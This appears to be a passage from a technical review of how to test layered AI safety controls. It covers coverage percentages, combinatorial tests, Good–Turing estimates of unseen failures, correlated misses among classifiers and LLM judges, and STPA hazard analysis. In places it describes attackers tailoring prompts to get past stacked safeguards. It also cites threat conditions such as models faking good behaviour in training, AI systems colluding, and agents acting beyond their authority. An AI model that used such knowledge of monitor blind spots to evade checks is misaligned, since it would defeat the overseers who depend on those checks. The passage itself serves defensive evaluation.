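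The "not evaluated" label is the most useful part of the scheme. Truong-Le and colleagues use it to separate the 382 missing results from the 139 weak ones, whereas assessors who use NIST's verdict "other than satisfied" group missing and weak results together. Truong-Le and colleagues also don't guess how the untested safeguards would perform.

Researchers have tested 42 per cent of the 660 pairs of attacks and safeguards that a source has linked. They have tested about 0.2 per cent of the 128,368 possible pairs of the 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, but most of those pairs make no sense. For example, nobody needs to test a filter for poisoned memories against an attack that never touches the agent's memory. Counting only the 660 linked pairs has a worse flaw, because it leaves out attacks for which nobody has proposed a safeguard, so those attacks do not lower the percentage.

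The totals also don't show whether the strong ratings are spread across 32 different attacks or concentrated on a few popular ones. A buyer would want to know how many of the 284 attacks face at least one strong safeguard.

Even the number of attacks depends on who counts them. Two coders who read the sources independently recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of their 367 distinct records matched. Their safeguard counts were 412 and 218. Truong-Le and colleagues were right to settle the differences by going back to the sources, but another team might easily have produced a different list and percentage.

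The list also includes 388 safeguards, out of 452, that are meant to prevent or detect an attack. Just two concern recovery afterwards, so testers could evaluate all 660 pairs and still learn very little about how to recover a compromised agent.

### Combinations of conditions

A control may handle each condition alone but fail when several occur together. Suppose the developer of the example classifier lists ten yes-or-no conditions that might affect it, such as whether a request is in English and whether it arrives as an image. Ten conditions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A program could test all 1,024, but human testers probably could not.

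Combinatorial testing needs fewer tests because it covers every setting of each small group of conditions, such as a pair, instead of every setting of the full set. Ten yes-or-no conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 180 pairwise settings. Each test sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 of the 180.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for the smallest number of tests that covers every combination of values for every pair of two-valued conditions. For k conditions, it is the smallest n for which the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ items from n − 1 is at least k, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Five tests are enough for up to four conditions, and six are enough for up to ten, since there are ten ways to choose three items from five.

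Their proof also gives a way to construct the six tests. Every condition is "no" in the first test. Each condition is then "yes" in three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three.

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is not in English | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It arrives as an image | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
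| It is part of a story | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It includes a pasted document | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web search is on | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The privacy filter is on | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It comes through the API | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The account is new | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user asks for computer code | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
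| It follows fifty earlier messages | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two choices of three tests from five share at least one test, and both conditions are "yes" in that test. Because the choices differ, each also includes a test that the other lacks, so each condition is "yes" in some test where the other is "no". The first test covers the remaining setting, in which both are "no".

A developer who ran these six tests could truthfully report that they cover 100 per cent of the pairwise settings, 69 per cent of the three-way settings (660 of 960) or 0.6 per cent of the full combinations (six of 1,024).

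Suppose the classifier fails only when a request is not in English, arrives as an image and follows fifty earlier messages. Each pair of these conditions occurs in at least one of the six tests, but no test combines all three, so the classifier passes every test. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, notes that pairwise tests leave the conditions outside each pair unconstrained.

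The best-known evidence on how often failures need three or more conditions comes from ordinary software. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single condition triggered 67 per cent of the failures in a NASA database system, while combinations of up to two conditions accounted for 93 per cent and combinations of up to three for 98 per cent. No failure in the systems they reviewed needed more than six. They still warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more, and consider it insufficient for critical software.

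Covering larger groups of conditions can take few tests. For ten yes-or-no conditions, Lawrence and colleagues put the minimum at 12 tests for all three-way settings and 24 for all four-way settings. The number grows quickly when conditions have more values. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, covering all three-way settings of ten conditions with four values each takes 151 tests, compared with more than 900 if the tests are purely random.

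It is doubtful whether the NASA percentages apply to a classifier. Ordinary programs contain explicit branches, such as an instruction that runs only if the pressure is low and the volume is high. A test that reaches a faulty branch usually exposes the fault. A learned classifier has no such branches and may catch a request but miss a paraphrase of it, so a single pass in each setting is very weak evidence. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one clean test is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes about 29 clean tests in the same setting.

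The percentage also depends on how the tester divides scenarios into categories. A "not in English" category, for example, treats Arabic and Welsh as the same. *M$^3$-Test* describes a case in which a tester alters both an image and the question about it. If the tester treats the altered image as one factor and the altered question as another, 100 per cent pairwise coverage requires testing every altered image with every altered question. If the tester instead splits each alteration into two factors, its type and its severity, the tester can report 100 per cent pairwise coverage with fewer tests, leaving some of those combinations untested.

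### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A tester can estimate how much a list of scenarios omits, without knowing what is missing, by counting the scenarios that have turned up exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose that 2,000 tests of a control produce 150 failures, which the testers sort into types. Some types appear dozens of times, and 12 appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new type of failure is

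P(new type) ≈ N₁ / n = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6 per cent

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of tests.

If no test shows more than one type of failure, exactly 12 of the 2,000 tests showed a type that no other test showed. A test removed at random therefore has a 12 in 2,000 chance of being one of them. The removed test stands in for the next one, so the chance that the next test shows a new type of failure is about 12 in 2,000.

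The control's overall failure rate in these tests was 7.5 per cent. If the developer repaired every type of failure seen so far, without causing new ones, the failure rate would still be about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, a service that received 100 harmful requests of the same kind a day could expect the control to fail in a new way on about four a week.

The estimate is rough because 12 is a small count, and the true chance could easily be 50% higher. It also depends on how finely the testers sort failures into types. If they decide that six of the 12 rare types are variants of common ones, the estimate halves. If no type has appeared exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is not a credible estimate.

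More importantly, future cases have to resemble the tests, as if both were drawn from the same pool. This is roughly true for a spam filter tested on a sample of last month's mail, at least until the mail changes. It isn't true when an attacker searches for requests that work and then repeats them, because a failure that would rarely occur by chance can then occur every time.

Even an unskilled attacker who tried random requests from the testers' pool would need only about 170 attempts on average to find a new type of failure. A skilled attacker would look outside the pool, in a language or format that the testers left out, where the estimate doesn't apply. A low Good–Turing figure is therefore good evidence about accidental failures but not about attacks.

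### The operating conditions of a machine

For a machine that moves through the physical world, the natural list of scenarios to test is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. Makers of automated vehicles call this set the operational design domain. A motorway system's domain might include rain, darkness and speeds up to 120 kilometres an hour, but exclude snow.

Two international standards, ISO 34502 and ISO 21448, guide the tests. ISO 34502 sets out a way to evaluate automated driving through scenarios, and groups dangerous scenarios by whether the danger starts in the vehicle's perception, the surrounding traffic, or the control of the vehicle. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and aims to reduce both the known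 and the unknown hazardous scenarios.

A coverage percentage covers only scenarios the developer knows about. For unknown hazards, the developer needs something like the Good–Turing count, which works better for vehicles than for chatbots because the weather does not change in response to testing. Developers can also measure how often it rains at night on a given road and weight their tests accordingly. But speed, distance and brightness are continuous, so someone must divide them into bands before calculating a percentage. A vehicle that has passed in every condition of its domain may also fail to detect that it is leaving the domain when snow begins to fall.

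A study of simulated robot arms shows a problem with judging tests by coverage. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two control programs on six tasks, such as passing a block from one arm to the other or opening a microwave. It devised eight faults to inject, including a slippery object, a delayed movement and a swapped instruction. Two programs, six tasks and eight faults would make 96 combinations, but 22 are impossible. For example, one program takes no written instructions, so they can't be swapped. The remaining 74 combinations are an unusually well-founded denominator for calculating coverage.

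Tian and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing tests, each limited to 600 tests over five repetitions. Their method, EAST, spreads the tests systematically over the 74 combinations. The second selects permitted tests at random, and the third applies the first rule that fits each task.

| Method | Combinations targeted, per repetition | Combinations with valid results, per repetition | Valid tests with a safety failure | Distinct failure patterns, all repetitions |
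|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 74 | 63 | 182 of 515 | 27 |
| Random | 59–63 | 53–59 | 197 of 546 | 39 |
| Rule-based | 12 | 12 | 248 of 600 | 8 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the column. EAST covered the most combinations, random choice found the most distinct patterns of failure, and the rule-based method found the most failures, though they fell into only eight patterns. A developer who wanted to know what could go wrong would have learned more from the random tests, despite their lower coverage. Tian and colleagues, to their credit, report this about their own method and conclude that coverage is not interchangeable with diversity of failures.

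The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The coverage figures describe single repetitions, while the count of failure patterns pools all five. Random choice can produce different combinations each time, so over five repetitions it may have reached nearly all 74 combinations. It also produced 31 more valid tests than EAST, although that hardly seems enough to explain 12 more failure patterns.

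EAST also shows that counting planned tests gives higher coverage than counting the hazards the robot actually faced. It aimed to test all 74 combinations but obtained valid results for 63, so its coverage was 100 per cent if planned tests are counted and 85 per cent if only valid ones are. In 123 of its 515 valid tests, the robot did not meet the hazard because the run ended before the fault mattered.

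Varying the tests was not enough to expose failures either. In 600 further runs, Tian and colleagues used the simulator's own random variations instead of the faults they had used before, and recorded no safety failures. A developer could have presented those runs as 600 varied tests with a perfect record.

Coverage also does not guarantee that the tester checks the right thing. Across the three methods, the robots completed the task in 281 runs despite breaking a safety rule on the way. In one run, the researchers changed the instruction from "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot let go of the container in the wrong place but eventually met the test for success, so a tester who looked only at the final position would have recorded a pass.

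All of this took place in simulation, with six tasks and two programs, so the failure rates themselves may not hold for real robots.

### A single risk coverage score

Managers and regulators would like a single score, and several frameworks include one. *AGENTSAFE* proposes a "Risk Coverage Score" that combines several measures, including the rates at which an agent's safeguards block hostile instructions, detect data leaks and interrupt harmful actions. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers could use the score to compare agents and weight its parts by the severity and likelihood of each risk. They give no formula for it and no results from using it.

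The score's name is misleading, because most of its ingredients measure how well the safeguards perform, not how many risks the tests covered. An agent that passed ten easy scenarios could score higher than one that failed a few of a hundred hard ones. Khan and colleagues also describe the score in two different ways, first as showing how comprehensively the safeguards address the identified risks, and elsewhere as measuring the agent's overall safety.

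Averaging also hides the weakest safeguard, as two invented agents illustrate:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions blocked | 98% | 85% |
| Data leaks detected | 46% | 85% |
| Harmful actions interrupted | 98% | 85% |
| Tool calls that follow policy | 98% | 85% |
| Average | 85% | 85% |

The two agents have the same score, but a hospital should not give Agent A its patient records. If Agent A's developer never tests for data leaks and leaves that row out, the score rises to 98 per cent. Counting an untested row as zero would remove the incentive to leave it out, but an untested safeguard would then get the same score as one that always fails.

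Weights only partly solve this problem. If data leaks count for half the score, Agent A falls to 72 per cent and Agent B stays at 85. But someone has to choose that weight from estimates of severity and likelihood, which are among the least reliable inputs to any risk model. If developers can set the weights after seeing the results, they can choose which agent scores higher.

A score can also look more precise than the tests justify. Khan and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a diagnostic agent's unauthorised attempts to open patient records be stopped within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure, by the rule of three. A bank of 100 scenarios, each run once, is far too small, even if every scenario concerns patient records and the agent passes them all.

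## Experiments and theory on controls working together

Evaluators can combine the results of several safeguards into a single figure by averaging or multiplying. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies: the chance that an attack gets past every layer is the product of the layers' miss rates, as long as the layers fail independently. If they do, two controls that each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests will together miss only 1 per cent.

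Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all fail in exactly the same circumstances. Testing each technique on its own can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Independence and correlation

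Two controls are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other misses the same request. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is then zero. It is positive if they tend to miss the same requests and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For miss rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows exactly from the definition of correlation. The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second corrects for misses that coincide more or less often than they would by chance. When each control misses 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09.

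| Correlation (ρ) | Requests that both controls miss |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.3 therefore makes the joint miss rate nearly four times the 1 per cent that multiplication predicts. The second control still helps, cutting misses from 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent, but a developer who promised 1 per cent would be badly wrong.

The joint miss rate of two controls can't exceed the miss rate of the better one, but it can be much lower. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models that err 10 and 5 per cent of the time. Both models err on the same case 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5 per cent if they are not.

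With three or more controls, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how many requests get past all of them. Suppose three controls each miss 100 of 1,000 requests, and every pair shares ten misses, as expected if the misses were independent. If each pair shares a different ten, no request gets past all three. If all the pairs share the same ten, 1 per cent of requests get past all three, ten times the 0.1 per cent found by multiplying the three miss rates.

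*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) concludes that testers should measure joint failure directly. On one set of mathematics problems, all the models in the study were wrong on the same 5.2 per cent of problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model based on pairwise correlations. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models was right.

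### Why separately built controls miss the same inputs

Controls generally don't fail independently, even when different teams build them without consulting each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for programs written separately to the same specification in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and the argument also applies to classifiers.

The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 90 per cent of harmful requests are easy, and each control misses 2 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because they use unfamiliar slang, and each control misses 82 per cent of those. Each control's overall miss rate is

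0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10 per cent

Suppose also that the controls are independent on any given request, so that multiplying is correct within each group. The joint miss rate is then

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8 per cent

The controls' misses have a correlation of 0.64, even though the controls do not influence each other. When the first control misses a request, the request is more likely to be a hard one, so the second control is more likely to miss it too.

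An input's difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen control misses it. In general, the joint miss rate is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Here that is 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676. Independence requires a variance of zero, so all inputs must be equally hard.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. The joint miss rate is then the product of the two average difficulties plus the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative.

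For example, suppose one control misses 82 per cent of requests in Arabic and 2 per cent of everything else, and another misses 82 per cent of images and 2 per cent of everything else. If a tenth of requests are in Arabic, another tenth are images, and none are both, each control misses 10 per cent of all requests. If their misses are independent within each kind of request, both controls miss only 0.36 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent overall.

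A developer should therefore choose a second control for its performance on the inputs that are hard for the first. But the developer can't determine the covariance of the two controls' difficulties from their designs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes the Eckhardt–Lee model as essentially conceptual because its parameters are hard to estimate.

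Popov and Littlewood also point out that testing can make programs more alike. In back-to-back testing, engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate only where the outputs differ. Each program becomes more reliable, but the faults that remain are increasingly ones they share. The same could happen to a classifier and a trained refusal if a developer repaired both using the same set of failed prompts.

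### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the classic experiment on independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

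Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs.

However, on 1,255 of the inputs, more than one program failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of such inputs would have been about 126. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

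The shared faults were mostly subtle mistakes about mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, which appeared in programs from both. Roughly half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs.

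Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, but only for this one problem. They said they didn't know whether the result extended to others, and they didn't conclude that using several programs was useless.

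Independence is much easier to disprove than to confirm. If two controls each miss one request in 10,000, independence implies that they both miss the same request one time in 100 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300 million tests without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. For more modest reliability claims, a few thousand tests may reveal a strong correlation.

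### Language models that check language models

AI developers often use one language model to check another's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' mistakes are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

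Kim and colleagues counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both a model and its monitor may therefore make them more accurate but somewhat less independent of each other.

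These percentages aren't estimates of ρ. A control that only allows or blocks can miss a harmful request only by allowing it, so two such controls that miss the same request always give the same wrong answer. The leaderboard percentages don't measure how often both controls are wrong, which is what matters for controls of this kind.

Kohli (2026) measured how often models are wrong on the same items in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

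The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the panel of nine was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

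Some of the errors are debatable because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed among themselves. Even so, the judges agreed with each other against the human majority far more often than they would by chance.

Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using probes to read some of the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, this share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

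This follows from the formula for joint misses, because changing the partner also changes p₂. A less correlated partner that makes more mistakes can leave the joint miss rate unchanged. Gorbett and colleagues found the reverse with probes. The probes' errors were slightly more correlated than those of text answers, but the probes were more accurate. Two models accepted the same false claim 9.1 per cent of the time with probes, against 13.3 per cent with text answers.

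In real use, there are usually no labels to show when two models have made the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of these mistakes without labels by asking about opposites, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. If both accept only the false statement, the check can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one. It therefore gives a minimum for shared error and can't show that there is none.

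### Shared causes

Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same part. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a self-driving car in which one program plans the route and another blocks dangerous manoeuvres. If both rely on the same AI system to locate pedestrians, neither can protect a pedestrian whom that system misses. Giving the safety program its own cameras and software would remove this shared dependence, although some scenes may be hard to interpret from any camera's images.

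Reliability engineers often summarise shared causes of failure with a "beta factor", the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disables the others. If two controls each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests and the beta factor is 0.3, shared causes alone make both controls miss the same 3 per cent of them.

Dung and Mai look for shared causes among alignment techniques, which are ways of training or modifying an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm. They examine seven techniques and ask whether each might fail under seven conditions:

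- developers are unwilling to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early on to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

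Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods. They train a model on human ratings, ratings from another AI system, or supervision from a weaker system. Dung and Mai find that the human-ratings technique is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and that the other two are vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than the number of layers suggests.

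Dung and Mai find that two other techniques, AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In AI debate, systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which directly modifies a model's internal activity, isn't affected by collusion, but a deceptive model might fool it. Poor generalisation could still cause both to fail.

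This analysis is useful for raising questions, but its findings are the judgements of two researchers, who call it exploratory. The table and the text also disagree in places. For example, a technique called iterated amplification is listed in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but described in the text as possibly prone to both. More fundamentally, two techniques that share a weakness may still fail almost independently if the condition that defeats them both almost never arises.

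### Four kinds of interaction

In a working system, one control can change what the others receive and when they run. The discussion so far has assumed that each control catches or misses a request without affecting the others.

| Interaction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several controls stop the same thing | The classifier and the model's trained refusal both stop a crude request for anthrax |
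| Masking | One control hides the signal that another needs | The privacy filter deletes the code of a pathogen strain before the classifier reads the request |
| Interference | One control disables or delays another | A slow classifier uses up the time allowed for a further check, so the system skips it |
| Accumulated false alarms | Each control adds some wrongful blocks of its own | Four controls with a false positive rate of 1 per cent each block up to 4 per cent of harmless requests |

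Redundancy is the purpose of layering, although it makes each control look less valuable when a tester removes it.

Masking can also hide a weakness from the testers. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes a system that limited how many requests a user could send per second. The test for leaks of sensitive information needed a sequence of requests, and the limit cut the sequence off before anything leaked. The system passed the test, but a developer who later removed the limit to improve the service could expose the leak.

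Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of interference in self-driving cars. A simple emergency brake reacts to anything in the road, so the main driving program may have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it. Combining signals can also cause problems, as in the 2018 Uber crash, in which the car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian.

When controls make correlated errors, together they miss more harmful requests but raise fewer false alarms. If the four controls with 1 per cent false positive rates all flag the same harmless requests, they block 1 per cent of harmless requests. If their false alarms are independent, they block 3.9 per cent. A developer who replaces a redundant control with a more diverse one may therefore catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones.

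### Switching controls off

The simplest way to test how controls interact is to remove one at a time and repeat the same attacks in a closed copy of the system. If the results don't change, the control may be useless or another control may be doing the same job, and this test can't distinguish the two.

A factorial design tests every combination of controls. Four controls have 2⁴, or 16, combinations: one with no controls, four with one, six with two, four with three, and one with all four. Removing one control at a time tests only five of the 16, the complete system and the four versions that lack one control.

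Two invented pairs of controls show what the extra configurations reveal. The figures are the share of harmful requests that get through.

| Controls switched on | Classifier and trained refusal | Classifier and privacy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier only | 10% | 5% |
| The other control only | 10% | 100% |
| Both | 9% | 60% |

In the middle column, removing either control from the complete system lets through only one more request in 100, but removing both lets every request through, as the top row shows. A developer who saw only the results of removing each control separately might wrongly conclude that both could be switched off.

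In the last column, the privacy filter masks information that the classifier uses, so adding the filter raises the share that gets through from 5 to 60 per cent. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one control depends on whether another is on.

Each added control doubles the number of configurations. At 1,000 requests per configuration, testing every configuration takes 16,000 runs for four controls and about a million for ten. A tester with ten controls could instead use the six-test array for ten yes-or-no conditions, which includes all four on-off settings of every pair. Six configurations may expose a pair of controls that work badly together, but they are too few to measure the size of each interaction.

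### The few experiments on AI controls

Researchers have rarely measured how failures coincide within a stack of AI defences. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found only one earlier study that had done so.

Yang tested five controls that check an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before it runs. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of the action for patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which the controls should block.

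| Pair of controls | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The rules missed more than either judge, but they complemented a judge better than a second judge did. The correlation between the two judges' misses was about 0.43, while the rules' misses were nearly independent of a judge's. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules with one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

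Yang then measured what the rules and a fourth judge each added to a group of three judges. Across the four such groups, the rules caught 31 actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge caught 21.

Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the share of actions that the rules missed on their own by a fifth, but it did not improve the stack, because every group of three judges already caught the additional actions. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of the actions on its own, yet added two catches to the stack. Functional tests of the rules alone would have wrongly ranked the cloud rules above the pattern list.

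The controls could refer an action to a human instead of blocking it, and the results above count a referral as a catch. Counting referrals as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Under that count, the rules add 86 catches and a fourth judge adds 22. The right count depends on whether a reviewer reads the referral before the action runs, so an integration test should include the reviewers.

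Yang's results apply to attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The developers had also improved the rules using some of the test cases, and the rules missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions in a separate set from unfamiliar fields.

The design also can't detect masking or interference. Each control judged the same text separately, and Yang calculated the combinations from the recorded verdicts, so no control could change what another received. The method is still an efficient way to measure redundancy.

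In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked the safeguards both separately and together. The full stack refused 83 per cent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 per cent predicted from testing each safeguard separately. One possible reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt before the next one checks it.

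Alotaibi and Ahmed had calibrated four of the seven safeguards to block just 1 per cent of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the high refusal rate shows that this calibration did not carry over to other harmless prompts.

Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. Some requests are easier to get answered, so successes coincide even without safeguards. Without this baseline, a tester might blame the safeguards for an overlap that comes from the requests.

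Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can attackers get the same harmful request past each safeguard if they tailor the wording to each one?
- Does the same wording get past both safeguards?
- What gets past the assembled system when attackers know what they are facing?

The formula for joint misses applies only when the same wording is used against both controls. An attacker may need one wording for the classifier and another for the privacy filter, and may not find one that works on both. Attackers can also defeat layered safeguards in stages, so results for single layers don't show the most that attackers can achieve against the whole system.

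Estimates differ on how much of the correlation comes from hard inputs. Among pairs that exclude their strongest safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71 per cent of the correlation to difficulty. Yang's estimates run from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts a miss. In Kohli's panel, difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

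These percentages measure different things, so they can't show whether the overlap comes from hard inputs. If it does, replacing one judge with another company's model will probably not help much. Developers may do better with a control that uses different information, such as the user's identity or the agent's permissions.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* also compares combinations of controls. Trained refusals alone stopped jailbreaks, and usage limits alone stopped runaway consumption, but only the full set of controls stopped an agent from acting beyond its authority. A developer who tested each control separately would have concluded that none of them worked against that threat.

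### Testing the assembled system

Testers can turn controls on and off to find out which ones matter under the conditions of the test, and run an end-to-end scenario to find out whether the controls achieve their purpose in normal operation. For the biological weapons classifier, a tester might open a new account, build up to a harmful request over fifty messages, and follow it through the privacy filter, the classifier, the chatbot and the human reviewers. The test passes if the harmful answer never reaches the user, whichever control stops it. The tester should also send realistic amounts of harmless traffic, since a reviewer may miss a real alarm in a queue of a thousand false ones.

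In fault injection across layers, the tester breaks one part of the system and watches the others. For example, if the disk that holds the log fills up, the classifier may keep blocking requests while the monitor that reads the log finds nothing new and reports no problems. If two judges use the same cloud service, disconnecting it shows whether both stop at once and whether the system then blocks actions or lets them through.

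When any control changes, developers need to repeat these tests for all of them, including the ones that didn't change. Lowering the classifier's threshold sends more cases to the reviewers, and a new privacy filter changes what the classifier reads. Some changes happen without the developer's knowledge. In Yang's study, the supplier of one judge answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version of the model from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field identifying the model that had answered each call, so a developer who didn't record that field wouldn't have known to repeat the tests.

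### Hazards without a broken part

Many serious accidents happen even though every component meets its requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures and note that engineers often overlook them by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. NIST's search for the faulty control in a "capability" would also miss them.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is designed to find such failures in advance. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe case.

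For the command "block this answer", the analysis might produce the following:

| How the command could be unsafe | Possible scenario |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't give it when it should | The privacy filter has deleted the strain code, so the classifier scores the request as harmless |
| The system gives it when it shouldn't | The classifier blocks a hospital's question about treating anthrax exposure |
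| The system gives it too late | The chatbot displays its answer while the classifier is still scoring the request |
| The system stops it too soon | A temporary block expires before a reviewer has read the conversation |

Every part could meet its specification in all four scenarios. The analysis doesn't give a miss rate or estimate how likely each scenario is, so it complements tests but can't replace them. Its quality also depends on whether the analysts included all the relevant people and machines in the diagram.

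Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who used STPA on an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases the analysis uncovered previously unrecognised hazards, which came from how people and institutions used the system.

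## Statistics from systems in use

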